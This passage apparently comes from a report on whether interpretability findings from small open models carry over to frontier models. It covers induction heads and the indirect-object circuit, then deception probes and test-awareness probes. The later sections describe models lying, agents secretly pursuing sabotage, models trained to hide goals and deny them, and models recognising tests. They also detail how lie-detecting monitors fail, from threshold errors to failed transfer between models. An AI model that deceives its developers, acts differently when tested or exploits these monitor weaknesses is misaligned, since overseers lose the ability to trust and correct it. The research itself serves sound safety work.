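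The researchers did not remove heads from their full-scale models. The cost of testing every head grows faster than the number of parameters, by their estimate in proportion to its 1.33rd power, so a model 1,000 times larger costs about 10,000 times as much to test. They also had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model during training, compared with 200 for the small ones, which made a coincidence in timing less informative. They summarised the strength of their evidence in a table:

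| Claim about induction heads | Small models without neurons | Small models with neurons | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Olsson and colleagues also graded each of their six arguments separately. They gave the argument based on removing heads no grade for large models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they found induction heads that also matched words across English, French and German, but they judged that these examples only made the hypothesis plausible. Their last argument was that large models probably work like small ones because all the measurements look alike. They graded this argument "Analogy", called the inference a matter of judgment, and urged caution about extrapolating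 to models many orders of magnitude larger.

The rival explanation they found most compelling is that a larger model has more heads and can therefore form other mechanisms that combine heads from different layers. If those mechanisms develop at the same time as induction heads, they could account for more of the improvement.

The table shows which kind of evidence supports each claim, and its blank cells identify the missing experiment. Joiner's experts gave the court nothing like this. But acknowledging a gap doesn't supply the missing evidence. An expert who relied on this paper to testify that induction heads produce most in-context learning in frontier models would be claiming more than the researchers did, and opposing counsel could prove it from the table.

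Writers who cite Olsson and colleagues do not always mention that they graded their evidence by model size. In his survey, Naseem describes induction heads as implementing in-context learning and cites Olsson and colleagues without mentioning model size.

### Two meanings of in-context learning

Most researchers use "in-context learning" more narrowly, to mean a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a model should answer "late". Olsson and colleagues knew of this meaning, usually called few-shot learning, but chose their loss measure because it was more general. They acknowledged that the measure does not isolate particular abilities.

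Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested whether few-shot learning is driven by induction heads or by function-vector heads, whose output carries information about the task as a whole, such as "give the opposite". They used 12 open-weight models from three families (Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2), with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in a new prompt, so that its examples no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced a head's output with its average. If the correct answer became more likely, the head carried information about the task.

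Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of the heads, starting with either the strongest induction heads or the strongest function-vector heads, and measured the models' accuracy on 19 tasks. Removing function-vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads in all 12 models. At first, removing induction heads seemed to do more damage than removing heads at random. But the two kinds of head overlap somewhat, so they repeated the test while leaving the top 2% of function-vector heads in place. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little harm as removing random ones.

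In the smallest model, which had 70 million parameters, induction heads and function-vector heads had similar effects. The difference between them widened as the models grew. A researcher who had tested only the smallest model and generalized from it would have wrongly concluded that induction heads were as important as function-vector heads in the models with billions of parameters.

The result is less damaging to Olsson and colleagues' findings than it may seem. By their own loss measure, induction heads still mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as size increased. Much of the apparent conflict came from using one term for two abilities, as the plaintiffs in *Rider* had used "stroke" for two injuries. The findings on small models remain in tension. In models below 160 million parameters, Yin and Steinhardt found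 that removing either kind of head affected the loss measure no more than removing random heads, whereas Olsson and colleagues had their strongest evidence in small models. The two teams used different models and removed different sets of heads, which may explain the discrepancy.

The training history suggests how both could be right. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started as induction heads, while no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction heads help a model learn the more complex mechanism that eventually replaces them. A model might therefore need induction heads to acquire few-shot learning but hardly use them for it afterwards. Olsson and colleagues had anticipated something like this when they wrote that their case was stronger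 for the moment of transition than for the end of training.

On other tasks, induction heads remain essential. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which models had to learn the structure of artificial token sequences from the prompt. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performed no better than chance. A model with 3 billion parameters also did much worse, but stayed above chance, so it presumably had another way to do part of the task. How much a model depends on its induction heads seems to vary with both the task and the model's size, and a trend that stops at 7 billion parameters does not establish how much a frontier model depends on them.

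### Twenty-six heads and one missing name

The indirect-object circuit involves many more components. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small on prompts like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 examples. But the correct name was not always the most likely next word, and its probability averaged 49%. This probably explains why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a test case, reports an accuracy of only 79.7%.

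Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. They attributed this to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups:

| Group | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
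| Induction heads | Use that information to locate the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | Reduce the attention that name mover heads pay to "John", the subject |
| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name mover heads | Raise the score of "Mary" if researchers remove the name mover heads |

An induction head usually predicts the token that followed an earlier match, which here would be the "went" after the first "John". In this circuit, other heads instead use its output to locate the first "John". The same kind of head can therefore serve different purposes within a single model.

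To measure how much of the behaviour the circuit explains, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. They left the neurons unchanged. In the complete model, "Mary" had an average advantage over "John" of 3.56 on a logarithmic scale, making it about 35 times as likely. With the circuit alone, the advantage was about 3.10, or 22 times as likely. The circuit therefore retained 87% of the logarithmic advantage, a measure they call faithfulness.

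A circuit can score highly for faithfulness and still be incomplete. When the researchers removed all the name mover heads, the advantage fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full one, so the researchers could not use faithfulness to tell which was the better account. In a harder test, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compared the results. They searched for the heads whose removal made the two differ most, found a difference of 3.09, nearly as large as the original advantage, and reported that their circuit had failed the test.

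### More Marys

If the model discards the repeated name, it should have trouble when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary between the other two. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the extra length was not the cause. The prediction from the circuit was correct, but the model still preferred the right name in about three-quarters of the sentences, and a procedure that discards every repeated name cannot explain that.

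Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, investigated such prompts in the same model. They measured the advantage of "Mary" over "John" in the whole model and in Wang's isolated circuit:

| Mentions of Mary | Whole model | Isolated circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
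| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

A ratio above 1 means that the circuit no longer behaves like the model it is supposed to explain. With three mentions of Mary, the model did much worse at the task, while the circuit did as well as before.

Nainani and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the way researchers isolate a circuit. In Wang's original sentences only John's name occurs twice, so the circuit includes a connection from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but none from any other name. Isolating the circuit cuts the connections it doesn't include. The isolated circuit could therefore detect that "John" was repeated but not that "Mary" was, so it always gave the right answer. In the complete model, some of the same heads responded to both names.

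The team then searched for the circuits the model uses on the new prompts. They found the same 26 heads and the original 110 connections, plus 10 more connections for prompts that mention Mary twice and 20 more for prompts that mention her three times. These circuits retained 77% and 78% of the model's advantage, respectively. Nainani and colleagues concluded that the original circuit generalises surprisingly well.

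That is true of the list of heads, but the explanation of what they compute needed revision. Discarding repeated names doesn't help the model choose when both names are repeated. The researchers found that one head mostly attends to whichever name came first, which may be part of how the model chooses, and left the rest for later work. An expert who cited the original 87% would have been accurate about sentences with one Mary, but could not have used that figure to explain the model's answers after someone added "Mary was happy".

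### A larger GPT-2 and the Pythia family

Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 medium, which has about three times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. As in the smaller model, only a few heads directly affected the answer, but some of them did not attend to the names, and the team suspected more complex behaviour. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick later examined GPT-2 medium in detail in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) and found all the kinds of component that Wang's team had described.

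Negative heads work differently in the two models. In GPT-2 small, they lower the score of the correct name, and Wang's team guessed that they make the model less confident in case it is wrong. In GPT-2 medium, the negative head attends only to the second "John" and lowers the score of that name, which helps because "John" is the wrong answer. It was also the most important head for the final answer. Someone who assumed that the head did the same job in both models would have wrongly expected it to lower the correct name's score in GPT-2 medium.

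Merullo and colleagues also studied a different task, in which they gave GPT-2 medium a list of three coloured objects and asked for the colour of one of them. The model always named one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 were the same as in the indirect-object task. The heads that should have suppressed the wrong options were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours.

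When the researchers forced those heads and the negative head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The improvement alone is not very surprising, since the researchers had supplied the information about which colours were wrong. Better evidence came from later layers, where the heads that copy the answer paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit. Knowledge of a small model had helped the researchers anticipate how parts of a larger one would interact on a new task, although both models belong to the same family.

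Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) made the most systematic comparison across sizes in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They used Pythia, a family of open-weight models whose developers published snapshots from throughout training. They worked out the circuit for the names task in the 160-million-parameter model, then checked whether its main steps were present in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, and at many points during training.

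For each step, they removed the heads that should perform it and compared the damage with the effect of removing every head that could influence that step. The expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect, and for more than 70% in the final step. These shares stayed stable through training even though the roles of individual heads changed. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began moving names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped after about 30 billion, but the model's performance held up because other heads compensated. Anyone who had identified that head in an early snapshot would have had an outdated description of the finished model.

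The models also differed in how they reached the answer. The circuit in the 160-million-parameter model did not use duplicate token heads, but those in the larger models did. Heads that lower the score of repeated words helped all the Pythia models by suppressing the wrong name. Such heads also helped GPT-2 medium, but Wang had found that they hurt GPT-2 small, the model with the original circuit. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits.

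Tigges and colleagues concluded that studying small models can sometimes provide insights into larger ones, but noted that they had chosen simple tasks that small models can do. A harder task might have several workable solutions, and models of different sizes might use different ones. The Pythia models also share training data and a design, so finding the circuit in all of them does not rule out that it depends on either. Its appearance in GPT-2 is therefore valuable, because GPT-2 belongs to a different family. But neither family is close to a frontier model, and Naseem's survey still lists whether circuits generalise across models as a question for future research.

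### What it means for two models to share a circuit

These studies often disagree about whether a circuit has "transferred" partly because they compare different things. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways in which components of two models can correspond:

| Correspondence | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
| Functional | Both models have heads that continue a repeated sequence |
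| Developmental | The heads appear after about 2 billion tokens of training in both |
| Positional | The heads are about halfway through the layers in both |
| Relational | The heads depend on an earlier previous-token head in both |
| Configurational | The heads' parameters occupy a similar region of the space of possible parameters in both |

Trott thinks a functional match is probably the only kind of match strictly necessary for saying that two circuits do the same thing. The other kinds can strengthen the case and help researchers describe how the circuits differ.

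To try out the scheme, he studied heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, which supply induction heads with their information. He used Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, in nine versions per size that differed in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. Comparing seeds is a minimal test, because a finding that does not hold when only the seed changes is unlikely to hold for a different model.

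In all four sizes, strong attention to the previous token emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Any two curves that start low, rise and level off will be strongly correlated, so the similar onset is more informative. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier, and their strongest heads attended somewhat more to the previous token.

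The heads' position was much less consistent. Even among the nine smallest models, which differed only in their random seed, the heads appeared sometimes in the third layer and sometimes in the fourth. Across sizes there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers, but not a reliable one. A researcher can therefore expect to find such a head in a new Pythia model but will have to search for it.

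Trott's largest model has 410 million parameters, while the largest one that Olsson and colleagues studied has more than thirty times as many. Trott also identified the heads only by where they attend, and did not test whether the models use their output. His results are good evidence that a simple attention pattern develops on a similar schedule in small models from one family, but they do not establish that a more complicated circuit would do so, or that the pattern has the same function in each model.

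Trott's distinctions make the other studies' results look less contradictory. The models are most alike in function. Induction heads formed in every model with more than one layer that Olsson and colleagues examined, and heads that move the correct name appear in both GPT-2 and Pythia. Timing during training also agrees well across studies, but it is weak evidence about a finished model, because some heads that Yin and Steinhardt followed began as induction heads and later became something else. The relations between components match only in part, since one Pythia circuit lacks duplicate token heads and GPT-2 may have a second way of building an induction head.

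Trott's list of five does not include how much a model depends on a component, although he says the list is not exhaustive. This is often what people most want to know. Two models could both have induction heads in similar layers with similar connections, but only one might need them to learn from examples. Yin and Steinhardt's results suggest that such differences emerge as models grow.

An expert who has all these studies but no access to a frontier model's parameters could reasonably say that a frontier model built as a transformer probably contains induction heads. They have formed in models across a thousandfold range of sizes, and continuing repeated text helps any model that learns by predicting the next token. She would have less support for saying that the model uses the indirect-object circuit, which researchers have confirmed only in two model families and up to 2.8 billion parameters.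 In either case, she could not say which heads are involved. If she testified that disabling the induction heads would stop the model from learning new tasks from a prompt, the studies would be evidence against that claim, because disabling them mostly did not have that effect in the larger models that Yin and Steinhardt tested.

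## Probes for deception and test awareness: from open-weight models to frontier models

Building a probe takes much less work than tracing a circuit. Researchers have fitted lie-detecting probes to dozens of open-weight models, the largest with about a trillion parameters. An expert who says that a lie detector would work on a frontier model can therefore cite far more evidence than one who relies on the indirect-object circuit.

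### Training and scoring a probe

A linear probe's weighted sum of a layer's activations h can serve as an estimated probability that the model is lying:

P(lie) = σ(wᵀh + b)

Here w holds one weight per activation, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. For example, if a layer has only two activations, 1.5 and 0.5, and the probe has weights 2 and −1 and a constant of −1, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until known lies get high values and known honest answers get low ones. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) also tests a simpler probe, whose weights are the average activations for lies minus the average activations for honest answers.

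To use the probe as a detector, researchers have to choose a threshold. A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest answers, so they often fix the false-alarm rate (the share of honest answers flagged) and measure the detection rate (the share of lies flagged).

Suppose a probe scores 100 honest answers and 50 lies. Of the honest answers, 98 score below 4 and the other two score 9 and 10. All the lies score between 5 and 8. A threshold of 4 catches every lie, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. If the user will accept only 1%, the threshold has to rise above 9, and the probe catches no lies.

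Many papers instead report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing models, but it can be high despite a failure like the one in the example, where it is 0.98.

*AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by AI agents, but at a 1% false-alarm rate the probe caught only 18.9% of the runs with falsification. At a 2% rate, it caught 56.8%. If 100 of 10,000 answers were lies, a detector that performed as the probe did at the 1% rate would flag about 19 lies and 99 honest answers, so about five out of six alarms would be false.

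The agents in that experiment ran on Google's Gemini, whose parameters are private. The researchers replayed the agents' transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and fitted the probe to its activations. Outsiders can use this method on any model whose transcripts they can get. But the activations come from the model reading the transcript rather than the model that lied, so the method cannot detect a lie that leaves no trace in the transcript.

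### A probe for Llama 3.3 70B

The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. They built it for Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving rebuilt the probe at the UK's AI Security Institute and described how it works.

Each training example combines a simple factual statement with an instruction to be honest or deceptive. The researchers cut the last five words from each statement and fitted the probe to the activations at the last five remaining tokens. The two versions of an example therefore differ mainly in the instruction. This stops the probe from relying on the wording of the answer, but the probe might learn to detect the instruction to lie instead of the lying itself.

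Goldowsky-Dill's team tested for this in situations where the model deceived without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) gives insider trading as an example. The team scored each answer by averaging the probe's output over the answer's tokens, and set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary, harmless answers. They reported a detection rate of at least 96%.

Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The method called for setting the threshold from the average score of each harmless answer, but the code used the scores of all the individual tokens in those answers. This can make the threshold too low. Suppose 98 harmless answers of 100 tokens each score low, and two of five tokens each score high. The high-scoring tokens are only 10 out of 9,810, so they barely affect a threshold based on tokens.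 The probe would then raise false alarms on both short answers, which are 2% of all the answers, twice the intended rate.

Correcting the calibration lowered the detection rate on a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%. The original researchers had warned that the threshold was unstable and that small changes, such as using a different layer, could greatly alter the detection rate. Anyone who had applied the 96% figure to a frontier model would have been extrapolating from a number that was wrong for Llama.

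According to Cooney and colleagues, Rowan Wang and others at Anthropic also found early on that probes of this kind performed poorly on a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. One failure cannot show whether probes get worse as models become more capable or whether something about Haiku was responsible.

### The same method in other models

Cooney and colleagues trained a new probe for each of 31 open-weight models, with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. They asked each model trivia questions that it could answer correctly under a neutral prompt, then gave it one of 64 prompts that encouraged lying or one of 64 that encouraged honesty. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies the probe flagged and the share of honest answers it did not flag, so guessing would give 0.5.

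The Apollo-style probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.84. These are some of the individual results, with each model's score on a capability index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis:

| Model | Capability index | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 14 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42 | 0.95 |
| GLM-5.1 | 51 | 0.91 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 0.84 |

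The detectors were generally more accurate on more capable models. For the four detectors the team tried, the rank correlation between capability and accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 would mean that accuracy always rose with capability. The poor result on Haiku therefore does not reflect a general decline as models become more capable. But capability only roughly predicts accuracy on any one model. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-27B have the same capability index but differ by 0.10 in accuracy, and accuracy on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model in the group, was no higher than on Llama.

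Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested probes on even more demanding material in *Telling FIBS*. The team, led from the research organisation FAR.AI, assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model should know is false. In most cases, the transcript alone is enough to tell whether it contains such a statement. For instance, a model might deliberately give a wrong answer, then reply "Yes" when the user asks whether it answered accurately. Because the labels don't depend on which model reads the transcript, the team could run the same transcripts through nine open models and fit new probes to each.

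They then tested the probes on AI agents that used tools to do an ordinary task while secretly working on a harmful one. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage than Kimi K3 did by reading the transcripts.

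Every probe did much worse on the smallest model of each family. The choice of question changed the AUROC by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5-2B, but by at most 0.06 on models with 9 billion or more parameters. Someone extrapolating from the 2-billion-parameter model alone would have been too pessimistic about how well the probes would work on the large ones.

Extrapolation could also have made a researcher too optimistic. On most of the larger models, the four probe designs the team compared had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other, so a researcher might reasonably have chosen the simplest, which combines linear probes from several layers. On Kimi K3 that design reached only 0.89, while two designs that use many layers and tokens at once each reached 0.98.

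These results support a fairly confident opinion that if the developer of an unstudied frontier model fits a new probe to it, the probe will probably distinguish instructed lies from honest answers much better than chance. In all but one of the models that Cooney and colleagues tested, the Apollo-style probe had a balanced accuracy between 0.72 and 0.95. That range is too wide to support a particular detection rate for the frontier model. The proponent would have to measure that rate on known lies from the frontier model, with a threshold set on the model's honest answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues set their thresholds on the test data and caution that false alarms may be a problem in real use.

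### When the lie changes as well

Nearly all the figures so far come from models that researchers told to lie or to pursue a hidden task. A frontier model that deceived its developer would probably do so for reasons it acquired in training. Extrapolating from instructed lies to that kind of deception is a separate inference, and it can fail even within a single model.

Cooney and colleagues trained versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to have a hidden belief or habit and to deny it. One version believes that the user is a woman, uses feminine word endings when it translates her sentences into French, and says it has no information about her gender. They kept only the lies in which the model's written reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

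The median balanced accuracy of the Apollo-style probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52 on these models, even though the team had retrained the probe for each one. At a balanced accuracy of 0.52, a probe that correctly passes 99% of honest answers catches only 5% of lies. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the problem was the threshold.

The training was not the only cause, because the Apollo-style probe also did no better than guessing when the team merely instructed an ordinary Qwen model to hide what it knew about the user's gender. The probe seems to have had trouble with this kind of lie whether the model was trained or instructed to tell it. Another probe, which the team trained on replies to the question "did you lie?", worked well on the instructed model (0.85) but was much less accurate on the trained ones.

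Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results on seven models from the same project and an eighth they trained themselves. Their probe's AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the remaining one. So the earlier failure was at least partly due to limitations of the earlier probes and their training data. But a much simpler test did about as well on average. It compared how likely the model was to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it had been truthful.

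Their eighth model also revealed a problem that better training data may not solve. The team had trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with users on a free plan. The probe caught 94% of the model's lies about this goal to business customers, at a 2% false-alarm rate, but flagged only 2% of its denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when talking to free users. An auditor who tested the model only as a free user would have learned almost nothing about how it treated businesses.

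A probe can do worse than chance on an unfamiliar kind of lie. *Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, is a collection of lies that open models told for various reasons. Moustafa and colleagues used four of its tests on Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. When the model lied about itself in a game of persuasion, their linear probe had an AUROC of 0.84. When it falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous, the AUROC was 0.13, which means that lies usually scored lower than honest answers.

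A new probe trained on examples from the same test reached 0.95, so the information was present in the activations. The first probe had learned a pattern that was reversed on this test. Moustafa and colleagues report that Kretschmar's team found an AUROC of 0.12 on the test in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.35 in Gemma 2 27B. The reversal therefore appears in three model families, though it is weaker in Gemma.

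The results from 31 models are therefore strong evidence that retrained probes detect one kind of lie in many models, but not that they detect other kinds. Fine-tuned lie detectors have the same problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained whole Gemma 3 models to recognise their own lies. The AUROC rose to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on others.

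The closest thing to an unprompted test uses models from Chinese developers. These models often make false statements about politically sensitive subjects, though no researcher had trained them to do so. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probes separated the most deceptive answers from the fully truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98, except in the smallest model. This is encouraging, but the researchers left out all the ambiguous answers, and repeating an official position is different from planning to deceive a developer.

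Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack cases of strategic deception that they can label with confidence. Existing labels can also be wrong. When Cooney and colleagues checked another of the *Liars' Bench* tests, their automated reviewer disagreed with the answer marked correct in 34% of the supposed lies by Llama 3.3 70B. Until better examples exist, a proponent can give a detection rate for particular kinds of lie, but not for deception in general.

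### Moving a probe to another model

In all these comparisons, the researchers fitted a new probe to each model. Reusing a probe from another model would take less work, but its weights have no fixed meaning outside the model it was fitted to. Suppose two models represent lying equally well, but lying raises the first of two activations in model A and the second in model B. A probe with weights 1 and 0 works in model A, but in model B it measures an activation unrelated to lying.

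Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have the same number of layers and the same number of activations per layer. Probes moved directly from one model to the other did no better than chance. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure between Llama and Qwen for probes that identify the type of moral reasoning a model is using.

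One remedy is to translate between the two sets of activations. Researchers run the same ordinary text through both models and fit a formula that estimates the activations of model A from those of model B:

h_A ≈ M h_B + c

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains how to transfer a probe from model A to model B using a formula that estimates h_A as M h_B + c, where M is a table of numbers and c is a constant. The probe for model A computes wᵀh_A. Substituting the estimate gives wᵀM h_B plus a constant, so the weights for model B are Mᵀw.

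For example, suppose model B has three activations, and the best estimates of model A's two activations are B's second activation and twice B's third. A probe with weights 3 and 1 in model A becomes a probe with weights 0, 3 and 2 in model B. Researchers add a steering direction to B's activations, so translating one from A requires a formula fitted the other way, from A to B. The formula's constant term drops out because steering adds the same change whatever the activations' starting values.

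The fitting requires no examples labelled as honest or deceptive. But the formula can transfer a probe successfully only if both models represent the property in corresponding ways, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that steering directions from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters mostly had similar effects in the 8-billion-parameter version. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that directions for changing a reply's language, when moved from a small Gemma 2 model to a larger one, worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

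Probes from models in different families are harder to align. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) compares the weights of truthfulness probes in Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. Rotating one set of weights to match the other as closely as possible raised their correlation from 0.10 to 0.31, which was still below the level found between models in the same family.

Bakker and Louizos run a few hundred reference texts, called anchors, through every model. They then describe any new text by the angles between its activations and those of each anchor. A text that is close to the first anchor and far from the second in one model may have a similar position in another, even if the two models' raw activations have nothing in common. With 300 anchors, each text becomes a list of 300 angles in every model, so one set of probe weights fits every model and they don't have to fit a formula for each pair.

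They compared transferred probes with probes of the same type trained directly on the target:

| Task and target | AUROC, trained on target | AUROC, transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer to a general-knowledge question, from Llama 1B to 70B | 0.960 | 0.948 |
| Unsafe replies, average of six models | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct, average of four models | 0.818 | 0.780 |
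| Whether a maths solution will be correct, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.785–0.787 | 0.524–0.531 |

The first row is striking because the target had about 70 times as many parameters as the model the probe was trained on. The last row shows that transfer can fail even when the target has the relevant information. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself worked, but the transferred probe was close to guessing, although transfer to the same model had worked well on general-knowledge questions. Bakker and Louizos could not determine the cause, and they found the failure only because they had labelled examples from the target. Losses were also larger at low false-alarm rates, which are the ones that matter in practice.

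None of those tasks involved lying. *Rift* (2026) applies a similar method to deception and reports an average AUROC of 0.933 for probes moved between model families, with all six pairs between 0.87 and 0.98. However, a test of whether the probes were responding to text length gave mixed results across families, so length may explain part of the success.

A probe may even stop working on its own model after an update. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for properties such as harmful requests and private information, then changed the two underlying models. Storing the parameters with less precision reduced the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. LoRA, a common form of extra training, did so in 43%. In a follow-up test, realigning the activations, again without labels, repaired every probe that needed it. An expert who relies on a probe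 therefore has to say which version of the model it was trained on, and test it again if the developer has trained the model further.

All these remedies reduce the need for labelled examples but still require access to the target model's activations. The developer of a frontier model can therefore reuse a probe from an older or smaller model, but outsiders usually cannot.

### Extrapolating a trend in test awareness

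Researchers can fit a trend across open models and extend it to a target model without access to that model. The most explicit attempt to do this concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognizes safety tests could behave well in them and differently afterwards. Anthropic has measured evaluation awareness directly inside Claude models, but outsiders have no such measurements for most frontier models.

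*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), by Maheep Chaudhary and colleagues, covers 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For every layer of each model, the researchers built a probe from 203 contrasting examples, subtracting the average activations for ordinary use from those for testing. They applied the probes to 400 other prompts and recorded how far the best layer's AUROC was from 0.5. They concluded that this distance follows a power law:

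distance = a × Nᵏ

Here N is the number of parameters, and a and k are constants. If k were 0.3, a model with ten times as many parameters would have about twice the distance.

Chaudhary and colleagues wrote that the law makes it possible to forecast the behaviour of larger models. But they gave no value for k, no measure of how well the curve fits, and no forecast for a model of any particular size, so later measurements cannot confirm or refute a specific prediction. The power law also cannot continue indefinitely, because the distance cannot exceed 0.5. If the distance were 0.4 at 100 billion parameters and k were 0.3, the law would predict an impossible 0.8 at a trillion. The curve must flatten at some model size, but these data are not enough to determine that size.

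The upper end of the trend depends heavily on one model, Llama 3.1 70B, since the next largest has 27 billion parameters. Choosing the best layer on the same prompts used for scoring may also exaggerate the trend, because larger models usually have more layers and so more chances of a high score by luck.

More seriously, the researchers left out the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend. They suspected that Qwen had been trained on test material, as other researchers had reported for mathematics benchmarks. An expert may discount contrary evidence for a good reason, as Pearson did with the three negative cell studies in *Rutledge*. But Pearson's reasons were specific to those studies, while the suspicion about Qwen came from different tests.

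Manek (2026) tested the suspicion directly in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*. He gave models the beginning of test questions and found no sign that Qwen could complete them from memory. The questions were also not unusually predictable for Qwen. These checks cannot rule out that Qwen was more generally familiar with writing about AI tests, but they weaken the case for leaving it out.

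Manek used the same kind of probe and the same test on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and three of Gemma 2:

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.791 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.792 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.754 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.660 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.586 |

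With 400 test prompts, chance alone could easily change an AUROC by 0.02 or 0.03, so the difference between the two largest Qwen models means little. The fall from 0.792 to 0.690 is harder to attribute to chance, and in Gemma 2 the AUROC falls at every step.

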